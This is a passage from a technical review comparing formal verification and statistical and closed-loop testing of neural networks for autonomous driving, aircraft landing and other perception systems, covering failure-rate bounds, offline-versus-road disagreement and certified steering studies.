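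The method does improve efficiency, and on three artificial problems with known answers it came within 1% of the true failure probability after 999 runs. For the runway detector, the true value is unknown, and the estimate relies on the model's predictions at points the simulator never ran. If the search missed a small failure region, the estimate would not include it. The 0.0058 figure is also a best estimate, not an upper bound like the 3/n limit.

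The choice of operating conditions matters as much as the search. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a normal distribution around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that detection is needed more often close to the runway. They stress that the estimate depends largely on these assumptions and recommend learning them from flight records. They did not vary the weather, time of day, roll angle or runway. The estimate is a rate per simulated image, so it does not give the chance that a whole landing goes wrong. The developers were using the method to supplement the evidence for US Federal Aviation Administration certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

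### Counting what was known before the test

The mile counts above leave out anything known about the car before it began to drive. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to claims the developer could already make. The contributor still defends the simple counts as a check on optimism, because they show how much evidence a claim would need even if nothing changed.

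Bayesian inference can include the earlier evidence, but the answer depends on the prior, the probabilities that an assessor gives to different failure rates before testing. In the conservative version that Salako and Zhao use, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation takes the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most b, and is already confident to degree θ that it is no higher than a stricter target ε. After n independent passes, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

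θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With b = 1% and ε = 0.1%, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after 83 passes. One who starts with 50% needs about 330, and one who starts with 10% needs about 570. The method thus reduces testing only for systems already supported by strong evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that relatively high prior confidence could cut the failure-free driving required of an automated vehicle to a feasible distance.

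The saving can disappear when failures occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the conservative method to RAND's example with 43 deaths. With the paper's assumed prior beliefs, the method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. Salako and Zhao add that if an assessor doubts independence and starts with too little confidence, even a long run of passes will eventually lower that confidence. A high θ therefore needs separate evidence, because otherwise the result merely reflects the assessor's optimism.

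### Sampling around a single image

The same statistics can describe robustness around one photograph. If a tester draws 300 camera angles at random from a chosen distribution, transforms the stop-sign photograph to match each one, and the network is right every time, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of angles from that distribution cause an error. Scher and Trügler measure robustness this way when they sample natural changes, as described earlier.

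The number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the image, so the method works on networks and images too large for verifiers. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples, which is slow but possible for a fast network. As with smoothing certificates, the chance that at least one statement is false grows with the number of images. To be 95% confident that the statements about 1,000 images are all true, the tester needs about 990 samples per image instead of the 300 needed for a single image.

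Durand and colleagues describe the guarantees from statistical verification as weaker than those from formal methods. They also differ in kind. Even if the statement tested by sampling is true, up to 1% of the angles may fail, and these may all lie between 3.0 and 3.1 degrees. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its confidence level applies to a worst-case claim.

### A low rate and a safe worst case

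A passed test campaign supports an upper bound on the failure rate over a distribution of inputs, while a certificate rules out every failure in a set of inputs. Neither implies the other. If a network fails on 0.1% of the fog range, no sound verifier can certify it for the whole range. Yet the network has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests over that range, and the resulting claim that its failure rate is below 1% would be true. A network may also have certificates against small pixel changes around 1,000 clear photographs and still fail at every fog density.

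A developer could use a certificate to bound the failure rate only if they also knew how often real inputs fall inside the certified sets. If 99% of them did, the failure rate could not exceed 1%. But estimating that share requires a representative sample from the road, which involves all the assumptions of an ordinary test. For small norm balls around test photographs, the share would be close to zero, because a car almost never records nearly the same image twice.

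For some purposes, neither figure is enough. In the mailing-list discussion, Phil Koopman (2025), who writes on automated vehicle safety, argues that public acceptance also depends on where the risk is concentrated and whether it moves from one group to another. A missed-pedestrian rate of 0.1% doesn't show whether the misses are spread over everyone or nearly all involve people in dark clothing at night.

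## Do failures on recorded data predict failures on the road?

Failures on recorded data only partly predict failures on the road. In an offline test, a network processes recorded or generated data, and its output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system acts on its own outputs, so a steering error changes where the camera takes its next image. A developer who has measured a failure rate offline still has to show that it applies to a moving car.

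Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this by applying the same perturbations to recorded data and to the live sensors of a full-size Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings, using one of two driving systems. The first used a small neural network, trained on 150 drives, to turn each front-camera image directly into a steering angle. The second grouped lidar points into obstacles by their geometry, without a neural network, and a planner steered around them. The lidar results are therefore evidence about how perception errors affect driving, and only indirectly about neural networks.

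The study used 41 camera perturbations at five severities and 31 lidar perturbations at three. Some imitate weather or a faulty sensor, while others, such as zigzag lines and swapped colours, are artificial patterns. The researchers applied each one in up to three stages:

- **Recorded data.** They altered a 128-second recording and compared the output with the output on the unaltered recording.
- **The car's computers.** They replayed the recording in the vehicle to see whether the software could alter each image within 33 milliseconds, or each lidar scan within 200.
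- **The road.** They altered the live sensor data while the system drove, starting at the highest severity and reducing it after each failure.

Five camera perturbations, including those for fog and rain, ran too slowly to use on the road, so the live camera tests included no simulated fog. Some physical models of snow took more than 20 seconds per lidar scan, so the researchers used simpler weather models for lidar. These models keep a point at distance d with probability exp(−α·d), where α increases with severity.

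### Small errors that ended in a collision

The table compares two measures on recorded data, each averaged over all severities, with the outcome on the road at the highest severity. The steering error is the mean squared change in the steering-wheel angle, in radians.

| Perturbation | Result on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | steering error 0.10 | collision after 96% of the route |
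| Camera: raindrops | steering error 0.80 | completed |
| Lidar: uniform noise | 94% of detections kept | collision after 10% of the route |
| Lidar: random thinning | 74% of detections kept | completed |
| Lidar: another thinning method | 97% of detections kept | collision |

A high-pass filter keeps edges and removes gradual changes in brightness. Its error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. The error with raindrops reached 1.88 at their worst severity, or about 79 degrees, and the car still finished. Uniform noise, which shifts the lidar points at random, left 90% of detections intact even at its worst severity, while random thinning left only 65%.

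Each of these cases is weak evidence by itself, because the study reports only one outcome per perturbation and severity. The high-pass filter caused the same offline error at every severity, yet the car completed the route at the fourth level and collided at the fifth. The filter may have had an effect that the offline error did not reflect, or the collision may have been partly due to chance.

The overall pattern is more reliable, and for the camera it supports offline testing more than the table suggests. Of the 36 camera perturbations tested on the road, 13 of the 18 with the larger offline errors made the car fail at the highest severity, compared with two of the 18 with the smaller errors. For lidar, the car failed with nine of the ten perturbations that removed the most detections and seven of the ten that removed the fewest, so a small loss of detections was weak evidence that the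 car would not fail.

Lambertenghi and colleagues find that offline error and road failures have a rank correlation of 0.56 for the camera and 0.40 for lidar, where 1 would mean that both put the settings in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. They also note that the five worst camera settings offline did not overlap with the five worst on the road. This adds little, because each setting was driven only once and dozens tie for the worst failure rate.

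### How errors build up, cancel or do no harm

Suppose that a perturbation changes the steering-wheel angle by 5 degrees. If the change alternates between left and right from one image to the next, the car barely leaves its path. If it always goes the same way, the path bends, and after a distance s the sideways drift is about

½ · k · s²,

where k is the curvature of the path. Take a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, whose front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel. Then k is about 0.002 per metre, and the drift is 0.4 metres after 20 metres and 1.7 metres after 40. The mean squared error is the same in both cases, 0.008, which is far below the figure for the high-pass filter.

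In practice the drift also changes the images, and a good network steers back. A simple model of this is

new distance from the path = a · (old distance) + b,

where b is the error added at each step and a is the share of the old distance that remains after the correction. If b is 1 cm and a is 0.9, the distance settles at 10 cm. If a is 1.05, so that the network makes the drift slightly worse, the distance passes a metre after 37 steps. With a at 0.9, even an error of 5 cm per step leads to only half a metre. A perturbation with five times the offline error can thus do less harm.

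An offline test doesn't capture the drift that a network's errors would cause, because the car in the recording doesn't respond to them. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one of four reasons why offline tests and driving tests disagree. Offline scores also usually leave out the reactions of other road users, and they do not depend on the details of the controller that turns a plan into movement. Finally, they penalise valid alternatives. In the Passat study, for example, the offline reference was the network's own output on unaltered images, so passing a parked car with a little more room would count as an error.

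In some road runs, the car drifted gradually before it failed. When black rectangles covered parts of the image, its average distance from its normal path was 0.75 metres in the completed run and 0.91 metres in the failed ones, excluding the last five metres before each failure. Simulated glare and darkness gave similar increases. With the high-pass filter, however, the distance was 0.83 metres in the completed run and 0.80 metres in the failed one, so accumulated drift does not seem to explain the most striking camera case.

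Location probably matters too. Most camera failures occurred at the start, around the middle of the route, and beside parked cars near the end. One second of bad steering at a bend can cause a crash, but it makes up less than 1% of a 128-second recording and may hardly affect the average.

For lidar, brief gaps in detection may matter more than the total number of missed detections. In the completed runs, the system kept at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within five metres. But the researchers saw detections vanish and reappear from one scan to the next, and they think this kept the planner from settling on a path. At five scans a second, the car travels 1.1 metres between scans.

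Delay is another possible cause. When noise was added only to the points on detected objects, 97% of detections were kept offline, but the car collided at every severity. The software that added the noise also delayed each scan by about 115 milliseconds, during which the car travels 0.6 metres. The offline test had no such delay. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because a perturbation that removed parts of the scan caused the same delay and the car still completed the route.

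### Real rain, glare and mud

The researchers then trained the camera network further, adding one perturbed copy of each training image. They drove the original and retrained networks three times each in each of five conditions: normal, wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops on the glass. Both networks completed every normal run. In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 of its runs and the original completed one of 12.

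That difference is too large to be chance, and it is the most encouraging result in the study. The added perturbations did not have to look much like real weather to help. The result is much weaker evidence that the retrained network is safe. By the arithmetic for passed test campaigns, 12 independent passes support a failure rate below about 22% for this mix of conditions, and three passes in glare only a rate below 63%.

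The drives also cast doubt on the simulated weather. The original network completed its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but with real raindrops it failed in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. The comparison is not exact, because the real-weather drives used the whole street and the simulated ones only part of it. Still, the large offline error for raindrops was a better warning of these failures than the live test with simulated drops.

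The severity scale may be part of the problem. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) set it by eye in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They strengthened each camera perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. The highest severity therefore does not correspond to a measured amount of rain, and it may be much harsher for one perturbation than for another.

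All the road evidence comes from one car on one street at low speed, and the camera network had been trained on that street, though in a different season. Of the more than 740 test runs the paper reports, 596 used recorded data, 119 were drives with artificial perturbations, and 30 were drives to compare the two networks. The paper also reports more than 48 hours of real-world driving. Covering the street at 20 km/h takes 81 seconds, so the 149 test drives account for less than three and a half of those hours.

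### Do simulated drives predict real ones?

A simulator lets a driving system's actions change what it sees next without risking a car, but simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's output. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real drives with a small model car on indoor tracks. They also tested mixed reality, in which a real car drives using real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The table shows how many runs failed in the three cases where simulation and reality disagreed.

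| System and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard obstacle course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, hard obstacle course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator was too pessimistic in one case and too optimistic in the other two, so a fixed safety margin would not correct it. When the researchers gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded, which suggests that perception caused the failures. The simulator was not fully photorealistic, and a more realistic one might be more accurate.

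*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Passat and a similar steering network on a 450-metre street in Munich. The real car completed all three runs. In CARLA, the simulator from the stop-sign example, the network failed every time after about a fifth of the route. When the researchers replaced CARLA's images with ones reconstructed from real recordings using Gaussian splats, the network completed all three runs, but its path was still outside the range of the real drives 67% of the time. The real car never failed, so the test does not show whether the reconstructed images would reproduce a real failure.

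### Better offline scores

Two other studies compared offline scores with closed-loop driving, mostly in simulation, and both found that simple average errors predicted driving performance poorly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for systems that plan a path from sensor data in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). For seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, where −1 would be perfect.

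A more elaborate offline score predicted the closed-loop driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. It checks the planned path for collisions and for leaving the road, then gives credit for progress, comfort and time to collision. Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score (0.83), and avoiding collisions predicted it less well (0.45). The system with the best offline collision result came only fifth in closed loop, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Some of the disagreement between the tests therefore comes from what they reward, since driving slowly is not necessarily unsafe.

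Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, are less optimistic about that kind of score. They tested 82 variants of a driving network in CARLA and found that that kind of score predicted closed-loop driving less well than their own measure, which gives more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. Their measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier offline measure. Eight systems of very different quality may be easier to rank than 82 variants of one design, which would explain part of the gap between 0.90 and these figures.

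On long routes with a small real vehicle, the unweighted error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted error did. No offline score has yet worked best in every setting, and none of these correlations comes from full-size cars.

### A proof about each image has the same gap

Suppose a verifier proved that no allowed perturbation changes the steering-wheel angle by more than 5 degrees on any image in the 128-second recording. The proof would still permit a 5-degree change in the same direction on every image, which, by the calculation above, could move the car 1.7 metres sideways in 40 metres. Like the offline test, the proof limits *b* at the recorded positions but does not determine *a*.

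A proof could go further if it also covered the positions that the car might drift into. If the error per step never exceeded B, and a never exceeded some value below 1, the distance from the path could never exceed

B / (1 − a),

provided the car started on the path. With B = 1 cm and a = 0.9, that is 10 cm. The developer would need bounds on the network's output for images from every position within that distance, as well as a reliable model of how the car responds to steering. No recording of a single drive contains all those images, so a scene model or a learned generator would have to supply them.

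An object detector's certified accuracy has the same weakness as recall, because it does not show whether the uncertified frames are scattered or consecutive. A developer can report the longest run of uncertified frames and where it occurred, and for steering, whether the errors tend to one side. Neither measures how the car would respond after the first mistake.

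## What happens when the same network is both verified and tested?

In the most direct comparisons so far, proofs and tests of the same network mostly agree. When they disagree, it is usually because they covered different conditions.

The comparison closest to road driving is the September 2026 simulation study by Ghalan and colleagues. They trained four small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Two steer on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter bends, both simulated in CARLA. On each road, one network learned from clear images only (the clear-trained network) and the other from clear, fog, night and low-sun images (the mixed-trained network). A separate controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. The networks have between about 5,000 and 102,000 ReLUs, few enough for a verifier to handle.

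To define the perturbation set, the researchers rendered pairs of images from the same camera position, or pose, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(condition − clear), for s between 0 and 1.

The only unknown is the strength s. The researchers divided its range into 16 parts, used CROWN to bound the steering command on each, and took the worst result. With only four parts, one bound was 7% above the limit.

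### From lane width to a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors. A centred car can therefore move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to either side before it leaves the lane.

As in the earlier example of steering drift, a constant steering error moves the car sideways by half the path's curvature times the square of the distance travelled. The curvature is Δδ/L, where Δδ is the error in radians at the front wheels and L is the wheelbase. At speed v, the car travels v·T in T seconds, so the sideways movement is

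y = v²·T²·Δδ / (2L).

With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, y reaches 0.668 metres when Δδ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks output steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the limit on that scale is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

T stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers fitted T to the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway, and used the same value on the arterial road.

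At each pose, the deviation is the steering command on the blended image minus the command on the clear image. The verifier averages the deviations over the whole lap and certifies the network if this average stays within 0.0120 of zero for every choice of strengths, including those where the strength changes from one pose to the next.

### Twelve verdicts

The car drove three laps in each case and failed if it left its lane at any point. The distance is the farthest the car strayed from the lane centre, and the limit is 0.668 metres. The table leaves out the four cases in clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition and the certificate is empty.

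| Road and network | Condition | Drive | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | fog | passed, 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway, clear-trained | night | failed | not certified |
| Highway, clear-trained | low sun | failed | not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | fog | passed, 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | night | passed, 0.26 m | certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | low sun | passed, 0.16 m | certified |
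| Arterial, clear-trained | fog | failed | not certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | night | failed | not certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | low sun | failed | not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | fog | passed, 0.59 m | **not certified** |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | night | passed, 0.30 m | **not certified** |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | low sun | passed, 0.67 m | certified |

Verification and testing agree in ten of the twelve cases, including all six on the highway. All five certified cases also passed the driving test. In both disagreements, the verifier did not certify a network that passed, which is a safer error than certifying one that fails.

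The agreement is less impressive than it looks. A much simpler rule, that a network keeps its lane only in conditions it was trained on, gets eleven of the twelve cases right. It is wrong only about the clear-trained network in highway fog, which the verifier got right. The researchers also verified a network only after it had driven within the limit in all its training conditions, so the mixed-trained networks could not fail the driving test.

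The highway results are also weaker evidence than the arterial ones, because the researchers had fitted T to the highway drives. But the highway verdicts don't depend much on the exact value of T. They all stay the same over a range in which the largest T is 1.7 times the smallest. The limit depends on the square of T, so it varies by a factor of almost three over that range.

### Why two clean drives got no certificate

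In the simulator, fog has the same strength along the whole road, but the proof allows its strength to differ from pose to pose. Suppose there are only two poses and two fog strengths, half and full. Half-strength fog changes the steering by 1.2 times the limit at the first pose and not at all at the second, while full-strength fog changes it by 1.2 times the limit only at the second. The average change is 0.6 times the limit if the fog has the same strength at both poses, but 1.2 times the limit if it is half strength at the first and full strength at the second.

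This happened with the mixed-trained network on the arterial road. No constant strength took the average outside the limit, but the researchers found sequences of varying strengths that did, reaching 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. A verifier with tighter bounds would therefore also have refused to certify the network.

Whether they matter depends on how quickly conditions can change. The poses are 1.6 seconds apart, or about 14 metres. Fog comes in patches, but it rarely goes from full strength to nothing and back within 30 metres, and darkness is even less likely to. A perturbation set that limited the change in strength between neighbouring poses would be more realistic, and the network might pass.

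Two other results give some independent reason to take the fog refusal seriously. The network used 89% of the available room in fog. The researchers also gave sixteen more networks the mixed training for the arterial road and tested their driving against a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

The night refusal has no such support, since the car stayed within 0.30 metres of the centre. In low sun, the certified network used nearly all of the 0.668 metres. The certificates therefore do not rank the cases by how much room the car had left.

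Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of the 133 arterial poses would give 10^133 combinations, too many to drive or sample. They are too many to drive, but the verifier only has to find the worst average deviation, which is the average of the worst deviations at each pose. Running the network on ten blends per pose, 1,330 images in all, and picking the worst at each pose would therefore find the worst of all those combinations. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between the ten.

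### Were there failures between the test cases?

The study's title, *Testing Between the Test Cases*, refers to failures at strengths that a test campaign would skip. In the fog and low-sun results given earlier, the clear-trained network's average deviation on the arterial road was within the limit at full strength but reached 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit at intermediate strengths. Both cases would have passed if the bound had been calculated only at full strength.

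This is a good argument for bounding the whole range. It does not show that verification found failures that driving had missed, because the car had already left its lane at full strength on every lap it attempted in both conditions. Nobody drove the intermediate strengths, which the researchers leave to future work. Convincing evidence would be a network that passes at full strength but fails at an intermediate strength that the proof had singled out, and none of the twelve cases fits that description.

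The two cases also expose a weakness in the criterion, because the verifier's verdict was right but rested on conditions that were not in the drive. The researchers suggest that the intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane, but the car drove only in full fog, where the calculated deviation was within the limit. The clear-trained network in low sun on the highway seems to be a third such case, since its average went outside the limit only when the strength varied.

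The most likely cause is the averaging over the lap. The limit of 0.0120 applies to an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the 133 poses cover more than three and a half minutes of driving. If the deviation were four times the limit on a tenth of the route and zero elsewhere, the average would be 0.4 times the limit, but by the formula above, the car would be 2.7 metres off course after 1.85 seconds in that tenth. About three quarters of the arterial road is straight, so the average could understate large errors in its bends.

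The researchers first used the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. Averaging over about two seconds would match the derivation better but would require poses much less than 14 metres apart.

### What else the steering proof leaves out

A blend differs from thinner fog because contrast falls exponentially with fog density. If full fog leaves a distant lane marking with 10% of its contrast, the half-and-half blend leaves it with 55%, but real fog of half the density would leave it with about 32%. For a nearby marking that keeps 90% in full fog, both figures are about 95%. No single value of s is therefore right for both near and far parts of the road. Low sun has a similar problem, because lowering the sun moves the shadows, while a blend shows the old and new shadows together.

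The researchers tried a physical formula for fog, which reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well. They abandoned it because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. Blends avoid this problem at the two ends, where they equal the rendered images. Nobody has checked whether the network reacts to the blends in between as it would to real intermediate fog. The study leaves out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images cannot represent.

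The deviation also measures only the change in steering caused by fog or darkness. On the arterial road, the mixed-trained network strayed up to 0.40 metres from the centre even in clear conditions, but the limit allows the full 0.668 metres for the effect of fog or darkness alone. If both errors pushed the car in the same direction at the same place, a certified network could leave its lane.

Finally, the proof covers only the captured poses. It uses no images from the 14 metres between them, or from the positions a car would reach after drifting, so it cannot show that the network would steer back. The formula with T substitutes for that feedback.

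### Traffic signs in haze

*DeepCert* (2021) made a simpler comparison on single images. For each image, the program looks for the lowest strength of haze, contrast change or blur at which a classifier mislabels it. Strength runs from 0, the original image, to 1, which for haze is a single solid colour.

The test version runs the network at strength 0.5. If the network's answer is right, it tries a higher strength, and if not, a lower one, halving the interval each time until it is narrower than 0.002. The proof version follows the same search, but at each step a complete verifier called Marabou checks every strength from 0 up to the current one. The researchers ran proofs only for haze, on their smallest networks and 30 images per dataset. For contrast and blur, they ran only tests.

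For German speed-limit signs, the proof and the test gave the same strength on all 30 images. On CIFAR-10, they differed for one photograph of a truck. The test found the first error at a haze strength of 0.365, but the verifier Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as a car at strengths of 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, classified it correctly at 0.18 and 0.2, and classified it as a bird at 0.365.

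In this example, the test overestimated robustness fivefold, partly because it used a halving search. The search must have found an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, and then tested nothing below 0.25. Testing every twentieth of the range in order would have found the error at 0.1. Only a proof can rule out errors that fall between the tested points.

In the tests, the best choice of network also depended on the conditions. The best sign classifier was right on 98.8% of unaltered images and the second-best on 98.4%, but the second-best did better under contrast changes and above a haze strength of about 0.7. Among the four simpler networks, the most accurate one lost its lead after even a little haze. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks were far more accurate than the simple ones on clean images (about 85% against 50%) but less accurate under heavy blur.

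Certificates against small pixel changes would not have predicted which networks withstood more haze. On one sign, the two smallest networks had the same pixel radius of 0.002, yet one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On two of the six signs for which *DeepCert* lists results, the network with the larger pixel radius withstood less haze. The listed radii come in steps of 0.004, so ties between them mean little, but the reversals are stronger evidence.

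A network can also appear robust by accident. The two best networks seemed almost immune to haze on 50 km/h signs because both classified a blank, haze-coloured image as a 50 km/h sign. A proof of robustness to haze up to strength 1 would be valid for such a sign, even though haze of that strength hides the sign completely.

### The result of a test depends on the search

A test can be compared fairly with a proof only if it searches well for failures. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a landing system at Airbus in which a network finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They searched for changes in camera roll and contrast that would cause a position error of more than 1,000 metres.

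One study compared three ways of searching for the settings that cause the largest errors, using 100 images. The first followed the gradient, as standard attacks do, the second picked settings at random, and the third divided the range of settings into rectangles and kept subdividing the most promising ones. The gradient search did no better than random picks when only the roll varied, and worse when contrast varied too. With roll of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error it found levelled off at about 500 metres, while the rectangle search found a median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. A tester who used only the gradient search would have thought the system considerably safer than a tester who used the rectangle search would.

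The limit of 1,000 metres is generous for a landing, and the researchers count a runway that the network misses entirely as an error of 5,000 metres. They propose using a verifier on the suspicious rectangles, since these made up less than a fifth of the range after ten rounds. That would reduce the work of finding failures, but a certificate for the full range would also have to cover the other rectangles, which only seem less likely to contain failures so far.

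The wildfire detector in *veriFIRE* was both tested and verified. Its developers first used random tests to find the faintest fire that the network detected satisfactorily. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the network would detect every fire at least that bright, up to a maximum brightness, at every position within a pixel and for every permitted blur. They made 2,011 attempts, each on a different background image and with a four-hour limit. The verifier proved detection in 548, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time in 1,251.

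For more than a quarter of the backgrounds the verifier could settle, the network could miss a fire at a brightness that had passed the tests. This is consistent with the test results, because the tests measured how often the network succeeds, while the verifier checked its worst case. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average and proofs more than two hours, so the verifier was most useful for finding failures.

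A second check examined whether brightening a fire, up to double its original intensity, could lower the network's confidence. It could for 877 of the 2,011 backgrounds. The drop was not necessarily large enough to make the network miss the fire, but few people would have thought to test for it.

A network can do better in tests and still fail verification. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a retrained network for controlling a car in traffic did notably better in simulation than its predecessor, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples, even though the network had only two layers of 16 neurons.

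### Proofs about the whole journey

Two studies went further than Ghalan and colleagues and proved statements about the vehicle's path. These proofs took into account how the vehicle's steering affects its next sensor input. In both studies, the network's input was very small.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a network that uses images of 8 by 16 pixels to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway. A learned generator produces the image for any distance from the centre line and any heading. The researchers divided the range of distances and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering over all the images the generator could produce, and a model of the aircraft's motion determined which cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step shows everywhere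 the aircraft might go.

The proof and the tests agreed. In simulated runs from nine starting positions, the aircraft always stayed on the runway and moved towards the centre. The proof extended this to every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small, and showed that the aircraft would be near the centre within 16 seconds. The proof was inconclusive for an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no room to turn.

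An earlier test of the same controller had found sequences of image noise that made it steer the aircraft off the runway. This does not contradict the proof, because the generator does not add such noise. The researchers also narrowed the generator's settings, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, after early verification results revealed odd images at the extremes. That was reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on a choice made after seeing results. They checked the choice by measuring how far each training photograph was from the nearest image the generator could produce. All of those photographs came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway.

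Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained twelve networks to steer a small racing car round a corridor corner using 21 lidar rays. A verifier tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. It succeeded for seven networks and ran out of time on four, and the verifier crashed on one. The researchers then drove the car with each network in a real corridor with the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times without covers. The table counts the runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

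| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the corridor's surfaces covered, the verified networks did no better than the others (91% against 90%). With the surfaces uncovered, one verified network completed none of its ten runs and another completed only two. The training algorithm mattered more than whether a network had been verified. In the uncovered corridor, networks trained with one algorithm completed 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with the other completed 22 of 60.

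The proofs assumed a corridor without reflections. When a lidar ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall, and the model used in the proofs did not include such rays. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, and one verified network was then safe in only 24% of runs. They tried to train a network to cope with the missing rays but did not succeed.

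## How do certificates and test results fit into one safety argument?

The verified networks that steered a racing car into the walls of an uncovered corridor had valid proofs. The proofs assumed that no lidar ray would bounce off a shiny surface, and a few drives in the real corridor exposed the mistake. People who want to combine the two kinds of evidence have this sort of division of work in mind. Their argument has four steps:

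1. Tests find the conditions that degrade perception, and check that the image model behind the proof matches what real cameras record.
2. Certificates cover the values of those conditions that lie between the tested ones.
3. Closed-loop tests check that the certified property really keeps the vehicle safe.
4. A monitor in the vehicle watches for conditions that neither the tests nor the certificates covered.

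### Does each step hold?

Tests can rank the conditions on a developer's list, but the list grows only if somebody thinks of something new to vary. Checking the image model is harder still. Schnitzer and colleagues set two requirements for simulated images in their case study of a driverless regional train, where a network marks the track in each camera image. The network's average scores on real and simulated images must differ by less than a chosen threshold. The activity of its neurons must also be similar on both, because the comparison of scores depends heavily on which images the developer has.

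These are sensible checks for test data, but a proof applies only if each real foggy image lies inside the perturbation set. Average scores cannot show that, because a network could score 95% on both real and simulated fog while failing in different cases. Schnitzer and colleagues consider a pixel-by-pixel comparison of real and simulated images infeasible. It may be possible for a fixed camera and a flat sign, photographed first in clear air and then in measured fog, but hardly for a street with moving traffic.

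The best evidence for the second step is the truck photograph in *DeepCert* (2021), where the verifier found an error that the halving search had missed. A denser series of tests would also have found it, and when only one parameter varies, such a series comes close to a proof. This is no longer true when many parameters vary, but verifiers also work poorly then. Certificates are therefore most useful when a few parameters vary together and a narrow region of failure would matter.

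The simulated steering study gives the third step some support, since proofs and drives agreed in ten of its twelve cases. Disagreements are also useful because a developer can investigate their causes, though only for conditions in which somebody has driven the car. If a certified network leaves its lane, either the developer proved the wrong property or the image model left something out. If an uncertified network drives well, the bound may be loose, or the proof may cover conditions that never occur.

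### What does a proof add to the same photographs?

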